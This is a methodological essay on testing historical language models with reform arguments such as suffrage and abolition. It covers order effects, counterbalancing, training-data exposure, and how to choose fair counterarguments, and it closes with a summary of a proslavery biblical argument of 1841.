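When the texts don't reply to each other, a researcher can treat an order effect as noise and average the results from several orders. For example, whether a model reads about women's taxes before or after it reads about their factory work has no bearing on whether women should vote. But reformers and their opponents often answered each other, and in that case the order is part of what the test studies. *The Tablet*'s remark about pork-butchers is a reply to Ward, and it is baffling to anyone who hasn't read her yet. Including orders that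 put the reply before her claim would mix results from the real exchange with results from one that makes little sense.

Nobody appears to have measured how large order effects are in a period model, so the evidence comes from people and modern models.

### How order affects people

In 1992 Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn proposed the belief-adjustment model, which Burns, Pothos and White (2025), in *Dwelling on the bad*, describe as one of the most complete quantitative accounts of these effects. It treats a belief as a number between 0 and 1 that changes after each text:

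*S*ₖ = *S*ₖ₋₁ + *w*ₖ·[*s*(*x*ₖ) − *R*]

Here *S*ₖ₋₁ is the belief before text *k* and *S*ₖ the belief after it. The strength of the text, as the reader sees it, is *s*(*x*ₖ), and *R* is the reference point the reader compares it with. When people judge whether a text counts for or against a claim, *R* is zero and strengths run from −1 to 1. The weight *w*ₖ depends on the direction of the text:

- For a supporting text, *w*ₖ = β(1 − *S*ₖ₋₁).
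- For an opposing text, *w*ₖ = α*S*ₖ₋₁.

The constants α and β are the reader's sensitivity to opposing and supporting evidence respectively, from 0 (none) to 1 (full). A reader who already agrees almost completely can become much less convinced but only slightly more convinced, so an opposing text moves them more than a supporting one does.

Suppose a reader with full sensitivity starts at 0.2 on women's suffrage and reads a reform text of strength +0.5 and an opposing text of strength −0.5:

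| Order | Start | After one text | After both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reform first | 0.20 | 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.5 = 0.60 | 0.60 − 0.60 × 0.5 = 0.30 |
| Reform last | 0.20 | 0.20 − 0.20 × 0.5 = 0.10 | 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.5 = 0.55 |

The same two texts leave the reader at a probability of 0.30 or 0.55, depending on their order. The difference is about 1.05 in log-odds, nearly twice the update from the suffrage pamphlet in the first example.

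A little algebra shows where the gap comes from. If the reform text has strength *a* and the opposing text −*b*, the final beliefs are:

reform last = *S*₀(1−*a*)(1−*b*) + *a*

reform first = *S*₀(1−*a*)(1−*b*) + *a*(1−*b*)

If one text supports the reform and the other opposes it, swapping their order changes the final belief by *ab*, where *a* and *b* are the strengths of the texts. This holds for any starting belief. The change is 0.25 for two texts of strength 0.5, but only 0.04 for two of strength 0.2. If both texts support the reform, their order makes no difference, because each reduces the remaining distance between the belief and 1 by a fixed proportion.

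Ibrahim and Shehata (1993), in *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment*, also summarise the model as predicting strong recency for conflicting information and no order effect for consistent information. An experimental test, *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993), found recency when the evidence conflicted. The effect was larger when the items differed more in strength, and training the participants did not remove it. The model allows for primacy too, for example when people give a single judgement at the end of a short series of simple items.

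For a Bayesian reader, the log-odds add up, so the order makes no difference. If the reform text adds 0.8 and the opposing text subtracts 0.8, a reader who starts at 20 percent ends at 20 percent in either order. But the order can itself be evidence, so an order effect can be rational. If Ward has read the ratepayer argument and still doesn't answer it, a careful reader may conclude that she had no answer, which the reader couldn't conclude if Ward wrote first.

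Whether the first text argues for or against reform may also matter. Burns and colleagues reanalysed three earlier studies and ran two new experiments. In one earlier study, 299 people read an argument for a change in behaviour and an argument against it, then rated how likely an average American was to make the change. Across the studies, a negative item changed people's responses to a later positive item more than a positive item changed their responses to a later negative one. If the same is true of a period model, putting an anti-suffrage text first would weaken the effect of a suffrage leaflet more than putting the leaflet first would weaken the effect of the anti-suffrage text.

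In earlier work, they also found that asking people for a rating after the first argument and before the second weakens the first argument's effect. This is another reason to ask a model the test question in copies of the context that are then discarded.

### Why fading memory is the wrong explanation for a model

The time between messages makes a large difference to how people respond to them. In 2010 Dennis Chong and James Druckman reported two experiments in which participants received competing political messages either together or days or weeks apart. Messages received together cancelled each other out. When the messages were separated, most people gave more weight to the recent one because the effect of the earlier one had faded. But people who had processed the information more deliberately had more stable opinions and gave more weight to the earlier message.

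In *Counter-Framing Effects* (2013), Chong and Druckman studied the timing and repetition of counterframes (messages that answer the other side's way of presenting an issue). The best strategy depended on the audience. People motivated to form a strong opinion from the first message tended to defend that opinion against a later counterframe, at least under some conditions.

These results don't directly show that a period model will favour the last pamphlet, because the first one doesn't fade while it is still in the context. Its words remain unchanged, and the model can draw on them when it answers, however long the researcher waits to ask. Unless the software has cut off the first text, a model that favours the last one must do so for some reason other than forgetting, such as giving more weight to words closer to its answer.

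Fading is a better analogy when the researcher trains the model further on the pamphlets instead of putting them in the context, because training on a later text can overwrite some of what the model learned from an earlier one. The order of training is therefore worth testing separately.

### Order effects in modern models

The cleanest measurement of order effects comes from biology. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) gave models ten experimental results and asked for the probability that a hypothesis was true. One result strongly supported the hypothesis, and the other nine were neutral. The researchers placed the supportive result first, fourth, seventh or tenth, and kept the neutral results and their order unchanged. They did this for 256 cases in each of three fields.

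The table shows how much higher the model's answer was when the strong result came first than when it came later, converted to natural log-odds. Igoe and colleagues made the Ibis0 models by training Qwen3, an open model, to give accurate probabilities.

| Model | First-position effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ibis0, numerical output | +0.23 | 0.19 to 0.28 |
| Qwen3, answering at once | +0.16 | 0.05 to 0.27 |
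| Qwen3, reasoning first | +0.05 | 0.03 to 0.07 |
| Ibis0, answering at once | +0.04 | 0.02 to 0.06 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −0.01 | −0.07 to 0.05 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −0.06 | −0.09 to −0.04 |
| Ibis0, reasoning first | −0.06 | −0.08 to −0.05 |

These effects are small, and even the largest would only move an answer from 50 percent to about 56 percent. They could still matter for a reform-argument test, since Qwen3's 0.16 is about 30 percent of the 0.54 update in the pamphlet example. Reasoning before answering lowered the first-position effect by about 0.1 in both pairs of models. A researcher who reads the probabilities of "yes" and "no" directly gets an answer without reasoning, so the results for models that don't reason first are more relevant.

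Nothing in the context opposed the strong result, so the design measures only the effect of position and can't show what happens when two sides compete.

*Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) collected 1,635 disputed yes/no questions and 15,058 passages from the web, then showed models one passage for each side in both orders. All the models were more likely to keep their initial answer when the passage supporting it came first. For Llama 3.1 70B, the probability of keeping it was 3.5 percent higher. If that means percentage points, the difference is about 0.14 in log-odds for a model that would otherwise keep its answer half the time, close to the figure for Qwen3. The belief-adjustment model predicts that the second of two conflicting texts will have more influence, so the language models differ from the typical human result in direction as well as size.

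Naphade found that asking for step-by-step reasoning barely changed the answers, which seems to conflict with Igoe and colleagues' result. The results probably differ because Naphade's models reasoned only after giving a first answer.

The same study has results on repetition that bear on cumulative exposure. Naphade gave each model up to ten passages against its initial answer, either all different or all paraphrases of one passage:

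| Model | Changed answer: different passages | Changed answer: paraphrases | Passages needed: different | Passages needed: paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 67.6% | 76.5% | 1.52 | 2.01 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 63.7% | 75.6% | 1.44 | 2.24 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.9% | 69.8% | 1.27 | 1.67 |
| Qwen3 32B | 67.3% | 73.7% | 1.34 | 1.95 |

When different passages changed an answer, they did so faster than paraphrases, but paraphrases changed more answers in the end. Tests of cumulative exposure therefore need a series of paraphrased pamphlets as a comparison.

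When the context began with one passage on each side, the models changed their answers less often and needed more passages before they did. Repetition also became less effective. For Llama 3.1 70B, different passages now worked better than paraphrases, though paraphrases still did better on average in some of the smaller models. This suggests that opening a series with a paired exchange would make the pamphlets after it less effective. The balanced start added texts instead of rearranging them, so this isn't quite an order effect. To measure one, the researcher would have to run the same series twice, with the same pair at the beginning and then at the end.

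In *Elicitation Matters*, Lei and Cooper (2026) showed language models points on an unknown curve one at a time and had them predict the rest, a procedure like cumulative exposure but with numbers instead of arguments. The models' confidence fell at first and then recovered. The fall came earlier when the most informative points came first, and later when the least informative did. A standard statistical method (a Gaussian process) ended in the same state whatever the order of the points, but the language models could end in different ones. A point that contradicted the others did the most lasting damage when it came late, since few points remained to offset it. Moral arguments may behave differently, but the result is a reason not to read much into a temporary dip during cumulative exposure.

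Order matters much more when a model chooses what to read. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, had ten models answer questions about invented people and events by searching a small collection of documents. The first page of results always held one document supporting the right answer, one supporting a wrong answer and one neutral document. Moving the document supporting the wrong answer to the top made models adopt that answer 7.6 to 66 percentage points more often. The effect was clear in nine models, but missing responses left the result for the tenth uncertain.

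When Xiao and Yu put all the evidence in the prompt instead of having the models search for it, they detected no order effect in nine of the ten models. The exception, Qwen3-Next, showed an effect of 7.5 points. For some models the effect was far smaller than with searching, falling from 66 points to 0.5 for MiniMax M2.5. The lack of searching may not explain the whole drop, because the prompt version also gave full texts instead of short previews and shuffled the remaining documents.

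Part of the reason is that the order of results affects which documents a model opens. With the wrong document on top, Claude Opus 5 opened the right document in 58 trials and never adopted the wrong answer in those. In the 142 trials where it didn't open the right document, it adopted the wrong answer 43 percent of the time. That can't be the whole explanation, because MiniMax adopted the wrong answer in 66 percent of trials even after opening the right document.

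People also behave differently when they choose their own reading. Druckman, Fein and Leeper (2012), in *A Source of Bias in Public Opinion Stability*, let participants in a health care policy experiment choose their own information over time, and the results differed dramatically from those of studies in which the researcher provides it.

In a reform-argument test, the period model reads only what the researcher supplies, so the small order effects are the better guide. The large order effects are a concern for a staged debate in which modern models search a library for period quotations. If one strong pamphlet always comes first in the search results, it may shape every debate, so the researcher should shuffle the results before the debaters see them.

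### Why the first text can have more influence

Most current language models process each token using only that token and the ones before it. If the ratepayer argument comes first and Ward's reply second, the model can use the argument when processing the reply, but not the reverse. The opening tokens can also affect every later step, while the closing ones affect very few.

Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Lost in the Middle*, tested this explanation by training small models from scratch to recall lists of 64 words in any order. The left-to-right models tended to begin with the first words on the list, as did an older type of network that also processes text in sequence. T5, a model that reads the whole list in both directions, was about equally likely to begin at any point in the list.

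Salvatore and colleagues then looked at attention, the mechanism that sets how much each token draws on the others. In many models, the first few tokens, called attention sinks, receive a large share of the attention despite carrying little meaning. When they disrupted the sinks, the preference for the start of the list disappeared and recall of the full list got worse. The disruption did not affect a separate task, recalling only the last few words.

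Recency had a simpler cause. Training models to recall the last few words made them better at recalling the end of the list. GPT-2 models trained on both tasks recalled the beginning and the end better than the middle.

A period model trained to predict the next word of old books probably gives more weight to both the start and the end of its context, the end because nearby words are usually the most useful for prediction. It is hard to guess which end will have more influence on a given model. With three or more texts, the middle ones may have the least influence. However, a model can recall an argument perfectly without being persuaded to change its answer.

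### Averaging over orders

With two texts, the remedy (counterbalancing) is simple:

1. Show the reform text and then the counterargument in a fresh context, and record the log-odds of a yes.
2. Do the same with the texts reversed.
3. Take the average of the two log-odds as the result and their difference as the order effect.

In the earlier example, the model answered yes 30 percent of the time when it read the ratepayer argument and then Ward's reply. Suppose it answers yes 38 percent of the time when Ward comes first. The log-odds are −0.85 and −0.49. Their average is −0.67, or about 34 percent, and their difference is an order effect of 0.36 in favour of the later text. With 400 answers in each order, the standard error of that difference is about 0.15.

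Averaging a model's answers over both orders removes the effect of order but not the interaction between the texts. Igoe and colleagues did this with a supporting result and a matching opposing one. When Qwen3 answered immediately, the joint update still differed from the sum of the two separate updates by about 1.74 in log-odds, roughly eleven times the model's first-position effect.

The number of possible orders grows very quickly. Five texts have 120 and ten have over 3.6 million. A Latin square reduces this to as many orders as there are texts, with each text appearing exactly once in each position. Here is one for four pamphlets:

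| Run | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | D | C |
| 2 | B | C | A | D |
| 3 | C | D | B | A |
| 4 | D | A | C | B |

In this square, each pamphlet also comes directly after each of the others exactly once. Rotating A, B, C, D instead would put B directly after A in three of the four runs, and any special effect of that pairing would distort the average. With five pamphlets, balancing which pamphlet follows which takes two squares, or ten runs.

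For longer series, the researcher can draw orders at random. Running each order in reverse too helps, because it gives every text the same average position. If the log-odds have a standard deviation of 0.4 across orders, the average of 20 independent random orders has a standard error of about 0.09.

These averages give the effect of the whole set of texts. To find the contribution of each one, the researcher can use the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 as a way of dividing the earnings of a group among its members. A text's contribution in a particular order is the log-odds just after the model reads it minus the log-odds just before. The Shapley value is the average of these contributions over all *n*! orders of the *n* texts:

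φ(text) = (1/*n*!) × the sum over all orders of (log-odds after the text − log-odds before it)

The ratepayer example has only two orders. The model's log-odds are −1.39 at baseline, 0.00 after the reform text alone, and −1.99 after the counterargument alone.

| Order | Reform text adds | Counterargument adds | Final log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reform first | +1.39 | −0.85 | −0.85 |
| Reform last | +1.50 | −0.60 | −0.49 |
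| Average | +1.45 | −0.73 | −0.67 |

The two averages sum to 0.72, the average change from the baseline, so the method divides the whole update between the texts.

Removing one text at a time takes less computation, but it can badly mislead when texts overlap. Suppose two leaflets make the same point, and the result rises by 0.60 whether the model sees one or both. Removing either leaflet changes nothing, so each appears worthless, while the Shapley value gives each of them 0.30. Asking the model which text mattered most is not a reliable alternative. When Naphade tried this with Llama 3.1 70B, the model picked correctly on only 26 percent of questions, judged by which passage's removal changed its answer most.

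The standard Shapley value is defined for totals that depend only on which texts are present. In a language model, the total can also depend on their order, so an exact calculation needs a separate condition for every partial sequence. That means 16 conditions for three texts, 326 for five and nearly ten million for ten. Sampling random orders requires far fewer. If the researcher asks the question after each text in a copy of the conversation, then discards the copy, one run through five texts gives a contribution for all five. Twenty random orders then need 101 conditions, including the baseline.

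### Why the spread belongs next to the mean

Suppose one model answers yes 34 percent of the time in both orders. Another answers yes 12 percent of the time when the opponent comes last and 65 percent when the reformer does. Their averages are close, at 34 and 38.5 percent, but the second model's answers usually match the side presented last, which a table of averages would not show.

For *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026), Wasson, Song and colleagues asked five models which of two moral violations was worse, using six sets of short stories about harm, unfairness, disloyalty and similar wrongs. They then swapped the order of the two options in each question. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and story set, the swap changed the model's ranking of the wrongs or whether it had a consistent ranking. With one set, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst wrong in one order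 and the second least bad in the other.

When the researchers averaged over all the sets and both orders, four of the five models appeared to have similar, sensible moral rankings, with physical harm at the top and disloyalty at the bottom. For at least three of them, the averaged ranking matched none of the individual sets. The researchers swapped options in a question, not arguments in a context, so the exact figures don't carry over to arguments, but the problem with averaging does.

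The researcher should publish the result for every order, or at least the mean, the standard deviation and the two extremes. Some of the spread will be sampling noise. With 400 answers and a yes rate of 30 percent, the standard error for each order is about 0.11 in log-odds, so a difference of 0.1 between two orders could easily be noise.

### When the texts answer each other

The order matters when one text quotes, answers or assumes another. Wayland's explanation of why God permitted slavery in Leviticus, for example, answers Fuller's use of the passage. If the model reads Wayland first, a weak result may only reflect the order. Independent texts, such as five leaflets that one suffrage society published in 1912, can usually appear in any order.

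The researcher can still vary the order within limits. Suppose the context holds two exchanges of three texts each, one about ratepayers and the other about the effect of politics on family life. The six texts have 720 possible orders, but only 20 keep both exchanges in sequence, so that every reply comes after the text it answers. Most of these interrupt one exchange with parts of the other, which a small model may find hard to follow. It is probably best to keep each exchange together and run just two orders, one starting with the ratepayers exchange and the other with the family exchange.

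The reformer's answer still comes last, and position matters in live debates too, where speaking order changed the verdicts. But other exchanges from the period end with the opponent. A set of twenty could include ten that end with each side, all cut to the same number of turns. The last position would then favour neither side across the set, and every exchange would keep its natural order. Putting a restatement in the final position, as in the test of *The Tablet*'s answer, checks each exchange separately.

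The order effect may be the most interesting result for a series that runs from Wollstonecraft in 1792 to the pamphlets of 1912. The researcher could present the texts in chronological order, in reverse and in several random orders. If the model's final probability is 55 percent in chronological order and averages 40 percent in the random ones, the historical sequence adds about 0.61 to the log-odds. Averaging the results across orders would discard evidence that the earlier arguments made the later ones more persuasive.

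## Do counterarguments need to be shown if the model was trained on them?

By 1913, Ward's objection that women lacked experience of foreign policy had been in print for 24 years. The training data of a model with a 1913 cutoff may well include it, so a researcher who shows the model a suffrage leaflet may not need to show it Ward's objection as well.

The case for leaving Ward out is that the model's baseline already reflects the opposition. If it answers yes only 20 percent of the time, decades of anti-suffrage writing in its training data are presumably part of the reason. Including Ward would present the opponents' arguments a second time, while the leaflet alone only restores some balance. Leaving Ward out is also closer to how people encountered such leaflets. A woman who took one in the street in 1913 got no reply with it, though she probably knew roughly what opponents would say.

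One reason to include Ward is that a model trained on an objection may not use it when answering. The prompt contains the leaflet's exact text, and a base model tends to continue the text it has just been given. If the objection plays no part in the answer, the model's agreement with the leaflet doesn't show that the leaflet's argument holds up against it.

Both cases tend to leave out the possibility that the model was also trained on the leaflet's own argument. Suffragists had already been publishing for decades by 1913.

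### Arguments people have already met

Political scientists call this problem pretreatment. In *Learning More from Political Communication Experiments* (2011 draft, published in 2012), Druckman and Leeper pointed out that almost all experiments on political messages ignored what participants had seen or heard beforehand. Their two studies, one in which they controlled the earlier exposure and one in which it had happened naturally, show that such exposure can change what an experiment finds. They also suggest that the public may contain two groups, people whose opinions react to messages and people who hold to their views dogmatically. An experimenter who finds no effect could easily mistake one group for the other.

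If people have already heard an argument, the experiment measures the effect of hearing it again. An argument that has persuaded nearly everyone it could persuade will then appear useless. This happens only if the earlier exposure changed people's views and the change lasted.

Suppose a period model would say yes 8 percent of the time if it were trained without any suffragist writing, but says yes 20 percent of the time because its training text included some. A leaflet that repeats the same arguments raises this to 22 percent. The researcher measures an update of 0.12 in log-odds, but the arguments had already added 1.06 during training.

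The researcher can't see the 8 percent without training a second model on the same text minus the suffragist writing. That is possible for TypewriterLM, because Luo and colleagues released its training data, but it would take another full training run. Training a pair of much smaller models would take less compute and might at least show whether the effect exists.

### What no change means before and after the cutoff

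Suppose a model with a 1913 cutoff is given a suffrage leaflet from 1912 and its answer doesn't change. The argument may be weak, or the model may not have followed it. The model may also have already learned the argument in training, in which case the result is very weak evidence of whether the argument ever persuaded anyone.

Using a text from after the cutoff removes part of this ambiguity. In 1917 the American suffragist Carrie Chapman Catt published an address urging Congress to give women the vote. A 1913 model can't have been trained on it unless it leaked into the training text. But Catt's reasons may be older than the address. If she repeats a point about taxation that suffragists had made for decades, that point may already be in the training text, and no change is still ambiguous. If the reason is new, no change is better evidence that the argument doesn't persuade this model.

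Later texts also contain news, which creates a different problem. Catt could mention that New York had just given women the vote and that the country was at war. A 1913 model might move towards yes because it learned from the text which side is winning, or fail to move because it can't interpret the references to the war. The researcher should cut the news where possible and test the news alone as a separate condition. If the full text raises the yes rate from 20 to 35 percent and the news alone raises it to 32, Catt's reasons added only about 0.13 to the log-odds.

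### Matching the cause to the cutoff

A model's training text may include the outcome of a dispute as well as the arguments. By 1930, women could vote on the same terms as men in Britain, and the United States constitution had barred states from denying women the vote since 1920. Talkie is therefore a poor choice for a suffrage test despite its size, because its baseline support for suffrage is probably already high. In 1913, national suffrage was still contested in both countries, though women could vote in several American states.

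| Cause | State of the question | Suitable models |
|---|---|---|
| Abolition of slavery | Settled in most of the British Empire from 1834 and in the United States in 1865 | None in English |
| Votes for women | Contested in 1913, settled by 1930 | TypewriterLM, the 1913 version of Ranke-4B |
| Contraception, interracial marriage, married women's paid work | Contested or widely rejected in 1930 | Talkie, the 1929 and 1933 versions of Ranke-4B |

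The causes in the last row come from the twelve questions that Yakura and colleagues asked talkie. Their list also includes women in high political office, the death penalty and abortion. Talkie and GPT-5.5 gave opposing answers to ten of the twelve, so on most of them an argument has a lot of room to move talkie's answer toward GPT-5.5's. For contraception, a researcher would have plenty of material from both sides published before the cutoff.

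A summary of the Ranke-4B project on daily.dev lists cutoffs of 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939 and 1946. Comparing the 1913 and 1929 versions on suffrage would show how much the baseline changed once the training text included the outcome. The difference would also reflect other changes in the text, but only 16 years of them.

Arguments for abolition need a model with a much earlier cutoff, before 1833 for slavery in the British colonies or before about 1860 for the United States. The closest English model is TimeCapsuleLLM, which has 1.2 billion parameters and was trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875. Its cutoff is too late for either, and in Luo and colleagues' test it correctly dated and explained none of 394 events from before that cutoff. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a model with an 1840 cutoff, but for Classical Chinese rather than English.

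An English version could start from TypewriterLM's training data, which goes back to 1700. But most of that text dates from 1800 to 1900, and stopping at 1830 would remove most of it. The resulting model would be weaker than TypewriterLM, which is not very strong itself. Until someone trains a better one, the practical option is still the narrower question of whether the Bible forbids slavery.

### When the context contradicts the training

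Most research on this conflict uses facts. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave 31 models false statements such as "The capital of Poland is London" and then asked for the capital of Poland. On average, the models gave the true capital 30 percent of the time, although those with at least 1.4 billion parameters could usually name it without the false statement. When a fluent passage of about 120 tokens replaced the false statement, every model followed the context more often, by a median of 19 percentage points.

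That favours showing the counterargument, since a leaflet is fluent and much longer than 120 tokens. But larger models answered from their training more often, as did most models when the question was about a country that people write about a lot. A leaflet may therefore override common objections to suffrage less often than obscure ones, and talkie's objections less often than those of the 4-billion-parameter Ranke models.

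The wording of the question had a larger effect than either. Qwen3-14B never gave the true capital in the question-and-answer format, but gave it 95 percent of the time when completing a sentence that began "Of course, the capital of". Chat tuning also changed the balance, in opposite directions for different model families, so a researcher can't assume that talkie's base and chat versions will behave alike.

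Earlier results vary just as widely. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares two experiments. In one from 2021, models kept the trained answer 47 percent of the time after researchers swapped a name in the text. In the other, from 2024, models followed a fluent false passage 96 percent of the time. The paper attributes the difference to the quality of the evidence in the context. But *Task Matters* (2025) found that models still drew on their training even when told to follow a text that contradicted it.

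Questions about suffrage don't have a right answer as questions about capital cities do, so an experiment on contested questions is more relevant. In *Factual Yet One-Sided*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) used 210 contested questions about public policy, technology and social institutions. They added one-sided documents to a searchable collection until these made up, on average, 18.9 percent of the debate documents on each topic. Two people checked a sample of 252 added documents and found that the sources supported all the claims. Claude Opus 4.8 then answered each question from five documents, and another model scored the answer +1 for support, −1 for opposition and 0 for neither.

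The researchers tried two remedies. In one, they chose two supporting documents, two opposing ones and a neutral one when the search returned enough of each. In the other, they warned the model that the documents might be unbalanced and told it to weigh the strongest evidence on both sides.

| What the model received | Supporting documents added | Opposing documents added | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
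| Top five search results | +0.373 | −0.325 | 0.698 |
| Top five and a warning | +0.256 | −0.291 | 0.547 |
| Balanced five | +0.153 | +0.038 | 0.115 |
| Balanced five and a warning | +0.024 | +0.019 | 0.005 |

Claude's training almost certainly included both sides of these questions, but its answers still followed the documents. The warning alone closed about 22 percent of the gap, while balancing the documents closed about 84 percent. If a period model behaves the same way, telling it that suffrage has opponents will not have the same effect as having it read an opponent's argument.

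However, Yang and colleagues told the model to answer using only the documents. The case for leaving Ward out relies on the model raising objections from its training, which that instruction forbade. The experiment therefore probably overstates how far a leaflet would keep a period model from using what it knows, and reform-argument tests should not include the instruction.

Cisneros-Velarde gave no such instruction in the printed prompts, and one-sided arguments still shifted the models' answers. However, Kaur found that models' answers were rigid on the claim that nobody can feel naturally homosexual, but fickle on whether a civilised society must always have people who command and people who obey. The makers of modern models train them deliberately on subjects like homosexuality, so this rigidity may be weak evidence about how a period model would respond. Still, it suggests that the need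 to show counterarguments can differ from one cause to the next.

On balance, the evidence favours showing the counterargument. Researchers can reasonably leave it out only if they can demonstrate that the model uses it unprompted.

### Finding out what the model already holds

The most direct check is to search the training text. Researchers can do this for TypewriterLM but not for talkie, because Levine and colleagues released talkie's weights in April 2026 without the training data. Researchers should search for the reasoning as well as the title, using several short phrases, because the software that turned scanned pages into text often garbled words.

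Finding Ward's article in the training data doesn't prove that the model learned much from it. Levine and colleagues found that, for the same amount of computing, models trained on conventional machine transcriptions learned only 30 percent as efficiently as models trained on human ones. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70 percent. Failing to find the article doesn't prove that the model never saw its argument, because other writers may have made the same point in words the researcher didn't search for. TypewriterLM's data is almost entirely books, so it may lack many suffrage arguments that appeared in newspapers and leaflets.

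For a model with open weights, the researcher can instead measure how surprising a text is:

surprise = −log₂(probability the model gives the text) / length of the text in bytes

A lower figure means that the model predicts the text more easily. The raw figure is hard to interpret, because a leaflet full of stock phrases is easy to predict even if the model wasn't trained on its argument. Surprise also doesn't date a text precisely. Levine and colleagues measured it for nearly 5,000 historical events and found that it rose after talkie's cutoff, but most clearly for events of the 1950s and 1960s, so a text from 1932 might be about as surprising as one from 1928.

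A comparison within one text works better. The researcher measures how well the model predicts Ward's objection after the ratepayer argument, then again after an unrelated passage of the same length. If the objection is much easier to predict after the ratepayer argument, the model has at least partly learned that opponents reply this way. Base talkie seems able to detect such connections. When Yakura and colleagues attached the completions of twelve moral statements to the wrong statements, the average token became less than half as probable.

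The researcher can also ask the model for its objections before giving it anything to read. Yakura and colleagues found that talkie only restated its verdict when they continued a sentence with "because", but gave a real reason when they began a new sentence with "The reason is that". To collect objections to suffrage, the researcher could supply "Giving women the vote is unwise. The reason is that" and sample a hundred completions. Talkie almost never gave the same reason twice in the same words, so someone has to sort the completions by meaning. This person shouldn't know which objections the test will use.

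If 15 of the hundred include the claim that women lack experience of foreign affairs, the model has learned Ward's objection. If none do, it may still have learned it, because a small model can recognise a point that it rarely produces. Even a model that can state an objection on request doesn't necessarily use it when answering the test question.

### The result that would decide the matter

That last gap can only be closed by adding the counterargument to the context and seeing what happens. If the update hardly changes, the model was probably using the objection already. The two-by-two design contains the necessary conditions, and the counterargument on its own turns out to be as informative as the pair. In this invented example the model says yes 20 percent of the time at baseline and 50 percent after the leaflet:

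| Counterargument alone | Leaflet and counterargument | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 19% | 48% | The model was already using the objection |
| 19% | 30% | The model knew the objection, but the leaflet crowded it out |
| 12% | 30% | The objection is new to the model, or it had given the objection too little weight |

In the top row, the update from the baseline is 1.39 in log-odds without the counterargument and 1.31 with it, so leaving it out would do no harm. In the other two rows, the update drops to 0.54 with the counterargument, so a researcher who showed only the leaflet would have overstated its success.

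In the middle row, reading Ward alone barely changes the model's answer, because her objection is already part of the baseline. But once the model has read the leaflet, reminding it of the same objection lowers the answer from 50 percent to 30. Testing Ward alone would therefore wrongly suggest that the model didn't need to see her objection.

The top row could also mean that the model can't follow Ward at all. To test this, the researcher can try counterarguments, preferably several, that a search suggests are absent from the training text. If these lower the answer after the leaflet from 50 percent to 35 while familiar ones leave it at 48, the model can follow a counterargument, and familiarity better explains the top row. If no counterarguments lower the answer, the model probably isn't following them.

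Showing that a change is small also takes more data than showing that it is large. With 400 answers in each condition, the 95 percent interval for the drop from 50 to 48 percent runs from about −0.20 to 0.36 in log-odds, which is compatible with both no effect and a loss of a quarter of the leaflet's update. With 5,000 answers in each condition, the interval runs from about 0.00 to 0.16. The researcher should decide in advance what size of change counts as small, and run the comparison separately for each cause and each model.

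## Which counterarguments make the contest fair?

If a researcher shows the model a weak opposing text, the reform argument will look better than it is. Spartacus Educational's *May Sinclair* reports that in March 1912 Almroth Wright, a leading British bacteriologist, argued in a letter to *The Times* that women were physically, intellectually and morally inferior to men. The letter caused great controversy, so many readers of the time knew it. But if a suffrage leaflet still shifts the answers of a model that has also been given Wright's letter, this shows only that the leaflet held up against a well-known argument, which may have been a weak one.

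### Three standards of fairness

The researcher could use the texts that people read at the time. The strongest reason to do so is that reformers had to overcome these texts. A Londoner in 1912 made up their mind with Wright's letter in the newspaper, rather than a balanced anthology. Replacing Wright with a better writer would not show how people at the time could have changed their minds. The difficulty is deciding whose reading to copy, since a Boston merchant and a Charleston planter in 1836 read very different texts about slavery.

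Another standard is to match the two sides' texts in length and quality. The best argument for it is that an argument's circulation has nothing to do with whether it is good. Wright could publish in *The Times*, while a suffragist with a better argument might have had only a leaflet and a street corner. Matching the texts removes that advantage. However, one side's arguments may have been better. Suppose readers rate suffrage leaflets from 3 to 6 on a seven-point scale, and no opposing text gets more than 4. To match the ratings, the researcher has to discard the best leaflets, and the result is then weak evidence of how good the suffragists' case was.

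The researcher could also pair the strongest cases each side made before the model's cutoff. An update means more if it survives the best reply available, which is also the reason for pairing texts at all. Both sides should stop at the cutoff because the winners of a dispute go on improving their arguments for generations, while the losers mostly stop writing. Without that limit, the suffrage side could draw on a century of later work and its opponents on almost none.

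These standards would matter less if they usually picked the same texts. The debates over slavery and suffrage suggest that they often don't.

### What the defenders of slavery argued

Thornton Stringfellow, a Virginia minister, published a defence of slavery in a religious newspaper in 1841. The text is online at Documenting the American South, a university digital library. He claims that God approved of slavery in the time of Abraham, wrote it into the law of Israel, and recognised it as lawful through Jesus, and that the institution is "full of mercy".

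Stringfellow begins by defining slavery as holding a person as property without their consent, to be bought and sold along with their children. He chooses this harsh definition because it is what abolitionists condemned, and he wants to show that the Bible allows exactly that. He then puts the burden of proof on his opponents by saying that conduct is sinful only if the Bible condemns it through a prohibition, a moral principle or the example of inspired men.

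He presented his evidence in biblical order, starting with Abraham, whom God favoured and who had 318 armed men born into slavery in his household. When Abraham's slave Hagar ran away from harsh treatment, an angel told her to go back and submit. Like Fuller, he cited Leviticus 25, which permits owning slaves, and he added that the apostles gave the masters and slaves in their churches separate duties.

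Stringfellow also sent the essay to a prominent abolitionist in New York and answered the biblical passages he received in reply. One was "do to others as ye would they should do to you". Stringfellow answered that this is the same principle as "love thy neighbour as thyself", which God gave to a nation that lawfully held slaves. He concluded that the principle regulates how masters treat slaves and cannot abolish slavery itself. Another passage forbade the Israelites to return an escaped slave. He argued that it covered only people fleeing heathen masters, because otherwise God would have let the Israelites buy slaves and then invited those slaves to leave.

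These replies are short and exact, which suits a paired test, but Stringfellow controls both sides of the exchange. His correspondent appears mostly as a list of Bible references. Barnes is a better opponent to pair with Stringfellow. In *An Inquiry into the Scriptural Views of Slavery* (1846), he opposed slavery and also treated the Bible as the nation's acknowledged moral standard.

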